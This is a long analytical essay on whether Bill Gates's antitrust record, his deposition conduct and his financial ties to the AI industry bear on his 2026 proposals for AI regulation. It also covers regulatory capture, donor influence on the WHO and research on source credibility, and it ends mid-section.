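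Microsoft fought Java partly by deceiving developers. It gave them tools that they believed would produce programs for any system, but some of the programs they wrote would run only on Windows. One internal document listed "Kill cross-platform Java" as a strategic goal. Microsoft also pressured Intel, which was developing fast software for running Java programs. Gates told Intel in August 1995 that this work threatened cooperation between the two companies. Later, when Intel's competitor AMD wanted Microsoft to support one of its chip technologies, Gates wrote that he would gladly refuse if Intel would "back off from their work on JAVA". Intel gave in to the pressure in 1997.

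These episodes matter to Gates's standing because the judges quoted his own emails and calls. He can't put the conduct down to overeager subordinates.

### The rulings of 1999 to 2001

The trial took 76 days, and Jackson issued his findings of fact on 5 November 1999. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts of Judge’s Finding in Microsoft Antitrust Case* (1999), he found that Microsoft could charge far more than a competitive price for Windows without losing an unacceptable amount of business. He also found that the company had forced Windows 98 users who had no use for a browser to take one anyway. Gates replied in a statement from Microsoft: "We compete vigorously, but fairly."

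Jackson ruled on the law in April 2000 and on the remedy that June. Microsoft appealed, and the appeals court ruled on 28 June 2001.

| Issue | Jackson, 2000 | Appeal judges, 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monopoly maintenance in operating systems | Microsoft broke the law | Upheld in large part |
| Attempt to monopolise browsers | Microsoft broke the law | Reversed |
| Tying the browser to Windows | Microsoft broke the law | Sent back for a new decision under a different test |
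| Exclusive dealing as a separate offence | Not proved | Not appealed |
| Splitting Microsoft in two | Ordered | Cancelled |

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reviewed the monopoly maintenance claim against Microsoft act by act. It upheld nearly all the findings about licences for computer makers, and those about the exclusive deals, the agreement with Apple, the deception of Java developers and the threats to Intel. But it ruled that Microsoft, even as a monopolist, was entitled to give its browser away and to write a faster version of Java for Windows, although both hurt its rivals.

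The claim about browsers failed because the government had never properly defined a browser market or shown that newcomers would struggle to enter it. Jackson had decided the tying claim under a rule that makes some bundles illegal almost automatically. The appeal judges thought this rule too crude for software, where adding features to a product often helps customers, and told the lower court to weigh the harm against the benefits.

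The appeals judges found it enough that Navigator and Java were plausible threats to Windows and that excluding such threats could help a monopoly survive. They did not require proof that Netscape would have beaten Windows in fair competition, and Jackson, the trial judge, had found too little evidence of that. Requiring such proof would have let a monopolist escape liability by eliminating rivals before anyone knew what they might become.

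Jackson's order would have put Windows in one company and the rest of Microsoft's business in another. The appeal judges cancelled it because he had refused to hear evidence about the remedy, barely explained it, and based it on violations they had largely thrown out. He had also given secret interviews to journalists during the case. According to those journalists, he called Gates's testimony "inherently without credibility" and said Gates had "a Napoleonic concept of himself". The judges described Jackson's ethical violations as "deliberate, repeated, egregious, and flagrant" and took him off the case. But they found no evidence of actual bias in the record and let his findings of fact stand.

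The government dropped its demand for a break-up in September 2001 and settled that November. Nine states and the District of Columbia sought tougher terms, but a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved most of the settlement a year later. Computer makers could promote rival browsers without fear of retaliation, and Microsoft had to disclose technical information that other companies' software needed to work well with Windows. Three independent experts, paid by Microsoft, could inspect its source code and interview its staff. The settlement was due to expire in 2007, but Microsoft took so long to produce usable documentation that the court extended parts of it until 2011.

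### The deposition and the European case

At the trial, the government showed the court video of Gates's deposition, his sworn pretrial questioning, and he did not testify in person. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deposition Testimony of William Gates* covers 27 and 28 August and 2 September 1998.

Gates's manner under questioning did him lasting damage. A courtroom report carried by CNN (1999) called him "argumentative, petulant, and forgetful" and described spectators chuckling and the judge shaking his head. In one email, Gates had called winning browser share "a very very important goal for us". When the government's lawyer, David Boies, asked which rival browsers he had been concerned about in January 1996, Gates replied that he did not know what Boies meant by "concerned".

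William Neukom, Microsoft's head of law and corporate affairs, said in a company statement that the government was making "an unfair personal attack on Bill Gates" by using selected clips instead of calling him as a witness. The Seattle Times' *Microsoft Trial -- The Gates Deposition* (1999), based on a reading of the full 684-page transcript, found that the government had portrayed the excerpts accurately. The transcript also showed Boies rephrasing a question dozens of times when he disliked the answer, which would try most people's patience.

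The deposition video shows that when his company had a lot to lose, Gates was prepared to be evasive under oath about matters he understood very well. But lawyers usually tell clients to volunteer nothing in a deposition, and nobody charged him with perjury. It would be unfair to conclude from the video that he lies in ordinary life.

In Europe, the dispute went on much longer. The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, fined Microsoft €497 million in March 2004. It found that the company had withheld information that rival server software needed to work with Windows, and had tied its media player to Windows. A European court upheld the decision in 2007. The Commission later added large penalties because Microsoft had been slow to comply. In 2013 it fined the company another €561 million for failing to show about 15 million users a choice of browsers, as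 it had promised in 2009. Microsoft blamed a technical error. Gates had stepped down as chief executive in 2000 but was still chairman.

### What Gates has said about the case since

Gates spoke about the case several times around twenty years later. At a New York Times conference in November 2019, he said the lawsuit had distracted him while Microsoft was developing software for phones. He thought that without the lawsuit, people would be using Windows Mobile instead of Google's Android. This claim is hard to test, but the timing makes it doubtful. The government settled more than five years before Apple released the iPhone, which left Microsoft plenty of time to recover. A few months before the conference, Gates had blamed his own mismanagement for losing the phone market, a mistake he valued at $400 billion.

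In a 2020 television interview, Gates said he had been naive at Microsoft because he had not realised that its success would attract the government's attention and had kept away from Washington. He has also argued against breaking up today's large technology companies, telling Bloomberg in 2019 that governments should ban bad behaviour instead, since splitting a company that behaved badly might only produce two that did.

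That last view fits his proposals for AI, which would restrict what developers may release but not how big they may grow. His regrets are more awkward for him. He was sorry about the harm the lawsuit did to Microsoft and how he had dealt with the government, but he did not admit in any of these remarks that Microsoft had treated Netscape, Apple or its own customers unfairly.

### Why critics hold his record against him

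Cliff Potts, who edits a small news site, attacked Gates's record the day after the August essay appeared. In WPS News' *Bill Gates Is Warning Us About AI* (2026), he recalled that Gates told Congress in 2007 and 2008 that the annual cap of 65,000 H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers was too low. In 2007 Gates said he favoured essentially unlimited access to such workers. In 2003 Microsoft acknowledged moving some technical support and development work to India to cut costs. Many American programmers thought these policies threatened their pay and jobs. Potts finds it ironic that Gates now wants the law to protect jobs from machines.

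The comparison is limited because immigrants who take programming jobs also spend their wages and start companies, which software does not do. Potts himself acknowledges that people can change their minds and that AI may well threaten jobs in a way that immigration and outsourcing did not.

The antitrust case allows a stronger charge of hypocrisy. When the government challenged Microsoft, Gates spoke of "the freedom to innovate". Now that other people run the leading companies, he wants governments to review those companies' products before release. A younger executive could fairly ask why the rules should come only after Gates has made his fortune. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Gates himself has conceded he might be a flawed messenger because of his vast wealth and his history as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive.

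A related complaint is that Gates gained from the kind of concentrated power he now worries about. Potts wants journalists to examine the interests of anyone who warns about technology from "the industry that made them enormously wealthy". The court rulings make this complaint more specific, since much of Gates's wealth came from a company that illegally protected its main product. But nobody can say how much of that wealth he owes to the illegal conduct. Windows was dominant before Netscape existed, and the courts never established that Navigator would have ended that dominance. His current investments raise a separate question of self-interest.

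The most serious charge is that Gates's record predicts how he would treat oversight. Jackson made a version of it in June 2000, when he ordered Microsoft's break-up partly because it "has proved untrustworthy in the past". He was describing the company, not Gates, and the appeal judges cancelled the order. But Microsoft's later behaviour gives the charge some support. It was slow to deliver documentation under the American settlement and to comply with the European decision, and it broke its promise to offer users a choice of browsers.

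Parts of the record favor Microsoft and Gates. In 1997 the government accused Microsoft of violating the first consent decree by bundling its browser with Windows 95, and an appeals court sided with Microsoft. Most of the later delays came after Gates had stepped down as chief executive. Still, anyone drafting rules for AI companies would be wise to assume that the companies will read every clause as Microsoft did, looking for loopholes.

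Microsoft's antitrust record supports part of what Gates proposes, his opposition to self-regulation for AI companies. In the 1990s Microsoft was a successful company with able lawyers and a strong belief in its own products, yet it deceived developers and threatened its partners when it saw a danger to its main business. If AI companies are under similar pressure, their voluntary promises are worth little. Readers who think badly of Microsoft's conduct therefore have more reason to agree with Gates about self-regulation, whatever they think of him.

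### What can be said in his defence

Gates's concession in the New York Times interview was sensible but easy to make. He admitted that his history might make people less willing to listen, but not that he had done wrong. He even thought the irony might help, since a warning from an "innovation lover" could be "even more poignant".

Gates also argued that he was unusually well placed to speak. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he described himself as a technologist and an insider who no longer had the profit incentives of running a company and had spent decades addressing inequality through his foundation. The claim about profit incentives is true in a narrow sense. A serving chief executive who called AI a net danger would upset investors and staff, and Gates has no such job to lose. But he may still have old loyalties. He avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name,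 although Microsoft is among those racing to help customers adopt the tools he fears.

Another defence is that the conduct the courts condemned happened long ago, when Gates was in his late thirties and early forties. He is now 70, and few people would want to be judged entirely by what they did at work 25 years ago. However, the passage of time also weakens his claim to inside knowledge. He has not run a technology company day to day since before the iPhone, and he knows today's AI laboratories through conversations and demonstrations.

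Gates's best reply may be one he has hardly used, that he knows from experience what happens when a government tries to control a fast-moving technology company after the event. The appeal judges praised the Microsoft case for getting from complaint to appeal in only three years, but noted that more than six had passed since the first disputed conduct, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By then AOL had bought Netscape, in a deal it announced a month after the trial began, and no remedy could have restored Netscape's chance to compete.

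Gates wants governments to check the most dangerous AI models before release. The Microsoft case is a decent argument for doing so, because AI moves faster than browsers did and a court could not undo a pandemic that AI helped cause. Gates also has first-hand experience of a settlement that let outside experts read his company's code. Microsoft still made very large profits during the inspections, which makes it harder for AI companies to claim that inspection would ruin them. The comparison is not exact, because the experts checked whether rivals' products could work with Windows and never had to approve a product before launch.

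### When a speaker's record counts

People can support what they say with testimony, asking the audience to believe that something happened because they report it, or with an argument, whose facts and reasoning the audience can examine without trusting them. Courts treat the two differently. A lawyer may attack a witness's honesty because the jury has to decide whether to believe the witness, but attacking the opposing lawyer's honesty does not answer that lawyer's reasoning.

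The appeal judges in the Microsoft case faced a similar problem with Jackson. His misconduct gave people good reason to distrust him, so the judges cancelled the break-up, which depended heavily on his discretion and which he had explained in only four paragraphs. They kept his findings of fact because they could check them against the trial evidence, which they did with what they called "painstaking care". If they had thrown out everything Jackson wrote because of his interviews, Microsoft would have escaped findings that the evidence supported.

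Jackson was tempted by a broader rule. Talking to a journalist about Microsoft, he quoted a Latin maxim that means "untrue in one thing, untrue in everything". He said he did not fully accept it, but that a person who has lied once invites suspicion. That suspicion is about right for testimony, though the maxim is wrong for arguments. If someone was evasive about his own emails, an audience has some reason to want confirmation of his other reports, especially where he again has something to gain.

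This distinction is harder to apply in practice, because few people have time to check every argument. A skilled advocate can also build a case that looks sound by leaving out awkward facts. A poor record is therefore a reason to examine an argument more closely and read its critics, but not to reject it. Most people decide whom to believe partly from their impressions of the speaker, a tendency psychologists have studied in experiments, but this does not show whether the speaker is right.

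A person's record matters most when others are deciding how much power to give them. If Gates paid for a prototype of his proposed international organisation and wanted to choose its directors, governments would have to consider how he had used power before. They don't need to consider this to decide whether data centres should admit inspectors.

### Three of Gates's claims

According to Axios's summary, Gates argues against comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions because those changes were slow and left the thinking to people. Farming employed about 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 per cent in 2000, an average fall of roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. If AI displaced 20 per cent of workers in a decade, the change would be about five times as fast. Gates is right that the older transition was slow, and his worry is justified if AI spreads through offices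 within ten years.

His conclusion that there will be "far fewer" new jobs also assumes that people will not find enough other work that AI does badly or that customers prefer humans to do. Economists can dispute that assumption without referring to Microsoft's treatment of Netscape. Potts distrusts Gates but still sees considerable reason to think AI is a different kind of threat to jobs, and readers ought to judge the claim separately from Gates in the same way.

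Gates's claim that the AI industry has ignored the danger lines it once set for itself is a mixed case. He told the New York Times that companies are "just full speed ahead and hoping that the good outweighs the bad".

Some of this is on the public record. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety policies with danger thresholds in 2023. Those policies mostly promised stronger safeguards once a model crossed a threshold, and a halt if the safeguards were not ready. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological weapons. "Ignored" is therefore too strong for at least one company on at least one danger, although critics can reasonably argue that the safeguards were too weak. Gates also counts mass unemployment and emotional dependence among the industry's danger lines, but there he seems to be recalling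 what people in AI said to one another over the years, so the public has mainly his word for it.

Gates gives no names, dates or documents to support his claim that AI executives hide their worries for the sake of fundraising, so the claim depends almost entirely on trust in him. His record is relevant because the story is vivid and supports his campaign, and he once gave unhelpful answers under oath about what he and his colleagues had been thinking.

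That is no reason to dismiss the claim. Gates knows many of the people involved, and the motive he describes is plausible because several AI companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, has openly voiced similar fears, and Gates complains that people attack Amodei for it. It is therefore likely that some executives are worried, but this evidence cannot establish how many are, or whether they hide it for the sake of investors.

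A congressional committee could learn more about the dangers of AI than Gates can prove, because it could question executives under oath about what their own staff have told them and demand the emails. The government used that method on Gates in the Microsoft antitrust case in 1998, and his emails were much more informative than his answers.

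## Gates's financial interests and the charge of self-interest

In his August 2026 essay, Gates acknowledges that he still has financial ties to the AI industry. He works with Microsoft and other AI companies as chairman of his foundation, and he says profits from his investments will go to the foundation. AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026) quotes his assurance that his views on AI "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself".

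These ties give him a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias his judgement, whether or not it does. Giving the profits away reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because a richer foundation can do more of what Gates wants done. How serious the conflict is depends largely on the size of the stakes and on whether his proposals would raise or lower their value.

### His ties to Microsoft

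When Gates left the board on 13 March 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that he would stay on as technology adviser to Satya Nadella and other leaders. The role seems to have been substantial. Current and former executives told Business Insider, in a report that Quartz summarised in 2024, that Gates advised on AI strategy, reviewed products, recruited senior staff and stayed involved in the partnership with OpenAI. One executive said the leadership team relied on him "very significantly". The terms of this work, which continued into 2025, are not public.

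His personal shareholding is not public either. Microsoft has to disclose the shares of its directors, its top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 per cent, and Gates has apparently been in none of these groups since he left the board. A Bloomberg profile from about 2024 put his stake at around 1 per cent, though he may have sold or given away some of the shares since. A stake of that size would have been worth about $31 billion at the May 2026 share price of $422, more than a quarter of the $108 billion fortune that Forbes credited him with in 2026.

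If a new rule raised Microsoft's share price by 1 per cent, a stake of that size would gain about $310 million. The foundation, which plans to give away $9 billion in 2026, would spend that gain in less than two weeks.

### What the foundation's trust owns

A separate body, the Gates Foundation Trust, holds the foundation's money. Its investments are better documented, because large American investment managers must list their US-traded shares every quarter.

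Microsoft once made up 27 per cent of the trust's holdings. IBTimes UK's *Why Bill Gates's Full Microsoft Exit Shouldn't Have Come as a Surprise* (2026) dates the sell-off from the last quarter of 2023. It sped up in the third quarter of 2025, when the trust sold about 17 million shares, or 65 per cent of what it had left. By 31 March 2026 the trust held no Microsoft shares, according to the copy of the filing in Blarkad's *GATES FOUNDATION TRUST* (2026). GeekWire reported that the last 7.7 million shares were worth about $3.2 billion.

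The trust had sold all its Microsoft shares five months before Gates published his essay. The foundation plans to close by the end of 2045, so the trust needs cash, and it has been selling other large holdings too. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold more than $2 billion of shares in Berkshire Hathaway and Waste Management. Its only new holding was a discount chain (Phillips, 2026, *Warren Buffett Stopped Giving Bill Gates's Foundation Berkshire Shares*). The Microsoft sale therefore does not mean that Gates had lost faith in the company or was resolving a conflict of interest.

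GeekWire describes the trust as independently managed, but Gates is its sole trustee, according to IBTimes UK. Cascade Asset Management runs it day to day, and Gates's own investment company is also called Cascade. He may well leave the choice of shares to others, but he has the authority to intervene.

The quarterly filings also cover less than half of the endowment. At the end of 2025 the foundation's endowment was worth $89 billion, while Blarkad's copy of the filing for that date listed $35.4 billion. The rest could include bonds, foreign shares, funds and private companies, so nobody can tell from the quarterly filings whether the trust has money in private AI companies. The trust's yearly tax return gives more detail but comes out much later.

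Some of the shares in the filings have a less obvious connection with AI. Going by the figures in Blarkad, in March 2026 the trust held about $4.5 billion of Caterpillar, which makes diggers but also generators for data centres. That holding had gained $861 million in three months. The trust also had roughly $79 million in Schrödinger, whose software helps drug makers design molecules, the ability Gates wants governments to monitor.

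### Power stations and charitable partnerships

Gates's clearest business interest in the growth of AI may be electricity. He founded the nuclear company TerraPower, which received permission in March 2026 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, as Fortune reported. In January 2025 TerraPower agreed to explore supplying power to the data-centre operator Sabey. Nvidia's investment arm bought a stake in TerraPower that June. In January 2026 Meta signed an agreement that could lead to eight TerraPower reactors, the first two of which could supply power as early as 2032.

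Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a climate investment fund that Gates also founded, has backed Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 megawatts from that company's first planned commercial plant. The rush to build data centres has given these businesses rich customers willing to sign contracts early, though they would have customers without AI. TerraPower is privately held, and the size of Gates's stake is not public.

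The foundation's agreements with AI companies are a different kind of tie because it mostly spends money on them. In January 2026, the foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme to improve African health care with AI, Fortune reported. The foundation had already joined other donors in NextLadder Ventures, a $1 billion effort to help Americans out of poverty, with Anthropic as a technical partner. It is also working to make AI models perform as well in African languages as in English. AI learning software is now the largest focus of its education spending, according to GeekWire.

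A charity that funds such work does not profit from it as a shareholder would, but the companies may. They gain experience in new markets and can associate their products with a good cause. Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, made a related complaint in The Nation about the foundation's gifts to corporations, including a $19 million grant to a Mastercard affiliate in 2014. The grant was meant to increase the use of digital payments by poor adults in Kenya, where Mastercard already wanted customers. The usual defence is that companies neglect poor countries unless somebody shares the cost. That is often true of medicines and could be true of AI in less common languages, but it is harder to believe when the company had already planned to expand.

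Gates also depends on these companies for the success of projects he cares about. That might make him reluctant to criticise them by name, even if he earns nothing from the partnerships.

### How rules can protect the companies they regulate

Critics who suspect powerful people of wanting regulation for their own benefit often speak of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. The economist George Stigler set out the best-known version of the idea in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot, such as keeping out new competitors.

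American aviation used to work this way. Airlines needed a licence from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services, and approved none. Congress removed most of these controls in 1978.

An industry can capture its regulators without bribing them. It knows more about its products than officials do, so they rely on it for information and often hire its staff. Companies are also more likely than customers to attend hearings, because a rule that costs the average customer a few dollars can involve a lot of money for each company.

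A sensible rule can also protect established companies from new competitors, because complying may cost every company about the same amount. Suppose a safety review costs $10 million per model. That adds 1 per cent to the cost of developing a $1 billion model but 50 per cent to the cost of a start-up's $20 million model, and the start-up may give up. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, though that works only if small models cannot do the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

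The economist Bruce Yandle described a political version of the problem in 1983, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported it because it brought them customers. Gates could likewise believe what he wrote in his essay and still help Microsoft.

Industries can also capture a government by keeping rules weak. If AI companies persuade officials that voluntary testing is enough, they gain at least as much as they would from a rule that hampers start-ups. Rejecting every rule that large companies might like could therefore lead to the weak regulation they most prefer.

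### Who would gain and who would lose

The table takes Gates's main proposals in turn. It shows likely effects, since most of them depend on details he has not settled.

| Proposal | Likely winners | Likely losers | Effect on companies and projects tied to Gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory review of models | People at risk from misuse, large developers with testing teams, firms that sell tests | Small developers, publishers of open models and their users | Microsoft and OpenAI face delays but perhaps less competition; Schrödinger could face monitoring |
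| Token tax | Workers whom AI might replace, governments | Sellers of AI services, chipmakers, companies that use a lot of AI | Microsoft and OpenAI lose sales; TerraPower could lose demand from data centres |
| Robot tax | Manual workers, governments, competitors in countries without the tax | Robot makers, automated factories and farms, their customers | Caterpillar and the tractor maker Deere could lose, depending on what counts as a robot |
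| Reserved jobs | People in those jobs and their professional bodies, customers who want a human | People who pay higher prices or cannot find a professional, AI companies | Microsoft loses some markets; the foundation's health and education projects might need exemptions |
| World organisation | Countries without leading developers, companies that prefer one set of rules | Developers that benefit from lax national rules, governments that want a free hand | Microsoft gains from uniform rules but loses if the body limits computing; the foundation could gain influence as a donor |

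Of Gates's proposals, model review best fits the theory of regulatory capture. Microsoft and its partners can afford testers and lawyers, and his proposed ban on releasing the most powerful models without lasting safeguards would remove some of their free competitors. His molecule test could also apply to small developers, such as a university group that trains a modest model to design proteins. An exemption based on size would defeat the test's purpose if that model could help someone make a pathogen. Government-funded reviews for small developers would reduce the unfairness without letting dangerous models through.

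The ban on open release could hurt the foundation's work. A clinic or a local software company in a poor country can adapt a free model without paying an American supplier for every query. If the best models were available only as a paid service, some of the people Gates wants to help would have less choice. He seems to think the danger of biological weapons outweighs that loss.

A token tax would take money from companies Gates is close to. Microsoft's AI business was earning revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year in spring 2026, according to IBTimes UK. A 5 per cent tax on that revenue would come to $1.85 billion a year. Microsoft could pass much of it on to customers, but it would then probably sell less. The tax would also not favour large companies over start-ups, since each would pay in proportion to its sales. Fortune reported that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of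 the chips that process tokens, said in August that he favoured taxes but disagreed with Gates's plan.

The robot tax could hurt the investments of the foundation's trust. The trust owns shares in Caterpillar, which sells self-driving mining trucks, and Deere, which sells self-driving tractors. Those shares were worth about $6.5 billion in March 2026, a fifth of the portfolio in the trust's filing. Gates has not published a definition of a robot. If lawmakers chose a narrow one, such as machines in factories and warehouses, both companies' products might escape most of the tax.

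If some jobs are reserved for humans, professions rather than companies could capture the rules. Doctors or lawyers could ask for protection in the name of human dignity when they mainly want to protect their fees. A rule that only a doctor may give a diagnosis does little harm in a city full of doctors, but in a district with one doctor for 20,000 people it would leave many patients without a diagnosis. GeekWire reports that Gates expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries because they are short of doctors, teachers and farm advisers, so he would presumably want different rules there.

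The effect of a world organisation on his interests is the hardest to predict. Large companies often prefer one set of international rules to dozens of national ones, and Microsoft has the staff to follow either. But if the organisation limited the computing power that developers could use, Microsoft would sell less of it and TerraPower's customers would need less electricity.

### What the record can show about motive

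Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its regulation, suspects a less direct benefit. She wrote *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (2026) the day after Gates published his essay. She thinks he treats generative AI, which produces text and images, as if it were the only real AI. In her view, this offers governments the part of the industry that runs up costs and shields the part that already makes money. She also thinks his confidence that AI's errors will soon disappear helps prop up the valuations of generative AI companies.

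Bryson's first point identifies a real gap, since none of Gates's main proposals deals specifically with the software that companies use to target advertisements or set prices. But his proposals on robots and his warning about autonomous weapons go beyond generative AI, so the essay does little to shield other kinds of AI from scrutiny. Bryson also agrees with him about those weapons, crime and children.

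Her point about valuations is harder to dismiss. If investors believe Gates that AI will soon be substantially better than humans at many tasks, they have a reason to pay more for AI shares, and he probably owns a lot of them. But they would also read that he wants governments to tax AI and keep it out of some jobs altogether, which he could have left out if he only wanted to raise share prices.

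Other critics see his investments as at odds with his calls for regulation. Dragu (2026) makes this charge in the title of an article for the conservative magazine The New American, *Bill Gates Joins Regulation Chorus Despite Ties to AI Funding*. But an investor might want rules for an industry because they would help his investments or because he thinks the dangers matter more, and we can't tell which from the investments alone.

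Little in the public record suggests that Gates designed the whole package to make money. The taxes would probably reduce the profits of companies he is tied to, and he proposed a robot tax well before the current AI boom. Reserving jobs for people would shrink the market for AI. Only model review looks much like a rule an established company would choose for itself, and Microsoft would still have to submit its models.

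Money would also be a weak motive for someone who has $108 billion and plans to give nearly all of it away. Gates may care more about his reputation after the Epstein disclosures or his place in history, or he may enjoy having influence. Financial filings would not show any of these motives, and he could have any of them and still sincerely fear AI.

The record also cannot prove that Gates is disinterested. His largest relevant holdings may be private, and people with a stake in a company can become sympathetic to its problems without noticing. He could settle some of the doubt by publishing his AI and energy investments and the terms of his work for Microsoft.

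### When a donor helps to pay for a world body

Even if Gates sold all his shares, there would still be the worry that a rich donor can influence what an international organisation does by choosing which of its activities to fund. His foundation's relationship with the World Health Organization (WHO) is the obvious precedent.

The foundation gave the WHO about $830 million in 2022 and 2023, roughly a tenth of its income. Only the United States and Germany gave more. According to WHO figures from early 2025, the foundation's contribution for 2024 and 2025 was $689 million, second to $958 million from the United States. The American withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, which probably left a private foundation as the organisation's largest remaining funder.

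Critics are concerned about the conditions attached to the Gates Foundation's grants as well as their size. Members' compulsory dues have covered less than a fifth of the WHO's budget in recent years, and most of the rest comes from donors who specify how it is used. Researchers writing in BMJ Global Health in 2025 counted $5.5 billion in grants from the foundation to the WHO between 2000 and 2024, nearly 60 per cent of it for polio. Polio now paralyses very few people, and a health minister in a poor country might have put more of the money into ordinary clinics.

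The influence can extend to experts who might otherwise object. In 2007 Arata Kochi, then head of the WHO's malaria programme, complained in an internal memo that the foundation's dominance of malaria research was making independent review difficult. He thought so many leading scientists depended on its grants that they had become reluctant to criticise one another's work. The foundation said it encouraged outside review.

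The foundation's defenders can point out that governments created much of this problem by keeping their dues low for decades and then asking the WHO to do more. The member states, not Gates, voted in 1988 to eradicate polio, and wild polio cases have since fallen by more than 99 per cent. The foundation has no vote at the WHO. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, wrote in 2023 that a private charity should not be among the largest funders of global health efforts, though he also said the foundation would keep using its influence.

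That is a good defence of the donations but a weaker defence of the WHO's reliance on them. Without the foundation, the WHO would probably have done less against polio and would not have found the same sum to spend on clinics instead. But a government that dislikes the foundation's priorities cannot vote out its chairman. In 2022 WHO members agreed to raise their dues in stages until they cover half of the core budget, which would reduce its dependence on every donor.

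A new AI body would be easier to influence because it would start small. Suppose it received $40 million a year from governments and divided the money equally between biological risks, cyberattacks, jobs and children. If a donor then gave $20 million for biological risks alone, that subject would rise from a quarter of the budget to half without any government voting for the change. The body would hire biologists, who would then identify more work to do in their field. The donor might be right about the danger, but poorer members could reasonably want a say in the body's priorities.

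AI companies would be even riskier donors, because the body might have to inspect them. They could also offer free computing power or lend staff, and an organisation short of both would find such offers hard to refuse.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has accepted private money for a project that governments still had to approve. In 2006 Warren Buffett offered $50 million, through a charity called the Nuclear Threat Initiative, towards a reserve of uranium fuel. Countries could buy from it if their normal supply failed, which would give them less reason to enrich uranium themselves. The offer depended on governments contributing another $100 million and on the agency agreeing to set up the reserve. Governments contributed the money, and the agency's board approved the plan in December 2010 after long arguments about whether it would limit countries' rights to their own technology.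 The reserve received its first fuel in 2019. Buffett put the idea on the agenda, but governments had to pay most of the cost and vote for the plan before it could go ahead.

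## How a speaker's credibility affects what people accept

Most people who hear about Gates's proposals will never read a court ruling or a share filing, so they will decide how far to believe him partly from what they already think of him. Psychologists call the quality they are judging source credibility. It combines expertise (how much an audience thinks the speaker knows) and trustworthiness (how honestly it expects the speaker to share that knowledge). According to a social psychology textbook from Macmillan, a source is credible only if it has both.

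Audiences judge a speaker's credibility by expertise and trustworthiness, and a speaker can have one without the other. A tobacco company's chemist, for example, may know a great deal about cigarettes and still be hard to believe. Because people judge these qualities differently, the same speaker can be credible to some and not to others. The dispute over Gates is mostly about trust, though his expertise also varies by subject. He has obvious expertise in software and has spent decades funding work on infectious disease, but he has no special training in labour economics.

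### How audiences decide that a speaker is biased

Listeners often wonder why a speaker is taking a position. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) described two kinds of bias they may suspect. A speaker with a knowledge bias is sincere but has a distorted view of the facts, perhaps because of a past job. A speaker with a reporting bias knows the facts but has a reason not to tell the truth, such as a hostile crowd.

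Critics could suspect Gates of a knowledge bias or a reporting bias. He has learned much of what he knows about today's AI from people who build it, and they may overrate it. He has also advised Microsoft for years, which gives him a reason to go easy on the company. Publishing his investments would help listeners judge the danger of a reporting bias, but they can only check for a knowledge bias by asking people outside his circle.

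Wood drew on two rules from the psychologist Harold Kelley. The first, discounting, is that listeners give less weight to the possibility that a statement is true when the speaker has an obvious motive for making it. The second, augmentation, is that they give that possibility more weight when the speaker has a motive to say the opposite.

### The same article under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how people respond to identical text when it is attributed to sources they trust or distrust. They first asked Yale history students for their opinions on many subjects and had them rate a long list of authors and publications. Five days later, Hovland visited the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets, each containing four short articles on selling antihistamines without a prescription, building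 an atomic submarine, the steel shortage and the future of cinemas.

The researchers varied the source that students saw named at the end of each article. Some students read that the submarine article was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent of the class considered trustworthy. Others read the same article attributed to Pravda, the Soviet newspaper, which 1 per cent trusted. The researchers also wrote two versions of each article, one for each side of the question, so that the result would not depend on one conclusion.

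Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings, half of them from trusted sources. Hovland and Weiss counted the readings that moved a student towards the article's conclusion and subtracted those that moved a student away. The net change was 23.0 per cent of the readings from trusted sources and 6.6 per cent of those from distrusted ones.

The students learned the facts about equally well whether or not they trusted the source. On average, they answered 3.36 of four factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 3.26 after reading a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss summed up the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it".

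The effect varied a lot by subject. Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36 per cent, while Pravda's produced none. On cinemas, a film-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine, perhaps because a film columnist probably knows something about the subject.

Four weeks later the gap had gone. Net opinion change had fallen to 12.3 per cent for trusted sources and risen to 14.0 per cent for distrusted ones. Psychologists call the rise a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that readers still remembered some of the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

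The experiment tested only students at one university, who had to read what they received, and many missed a session. It also had no neutral source, so nobody can tell whether trusted names increased acceptance or distrusted names reduced it. Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found it mainly when people encountered strong arguments before learning that the source was unreliable.

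Gates's readers usually see his name before his arguments, often in the headline. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect, in which people become more receptive to a distrusted speaker's claim as they stop connecting it with the speaker, when people closely associate a speaker with a cause. Readers might still remember some of Gates's ideas, such as the case for a token tax, and forget that they came from him, but they are unlikely to forget the source of something they remember as "Bill Gates's plan for AI".

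### Speaking against one's own interest

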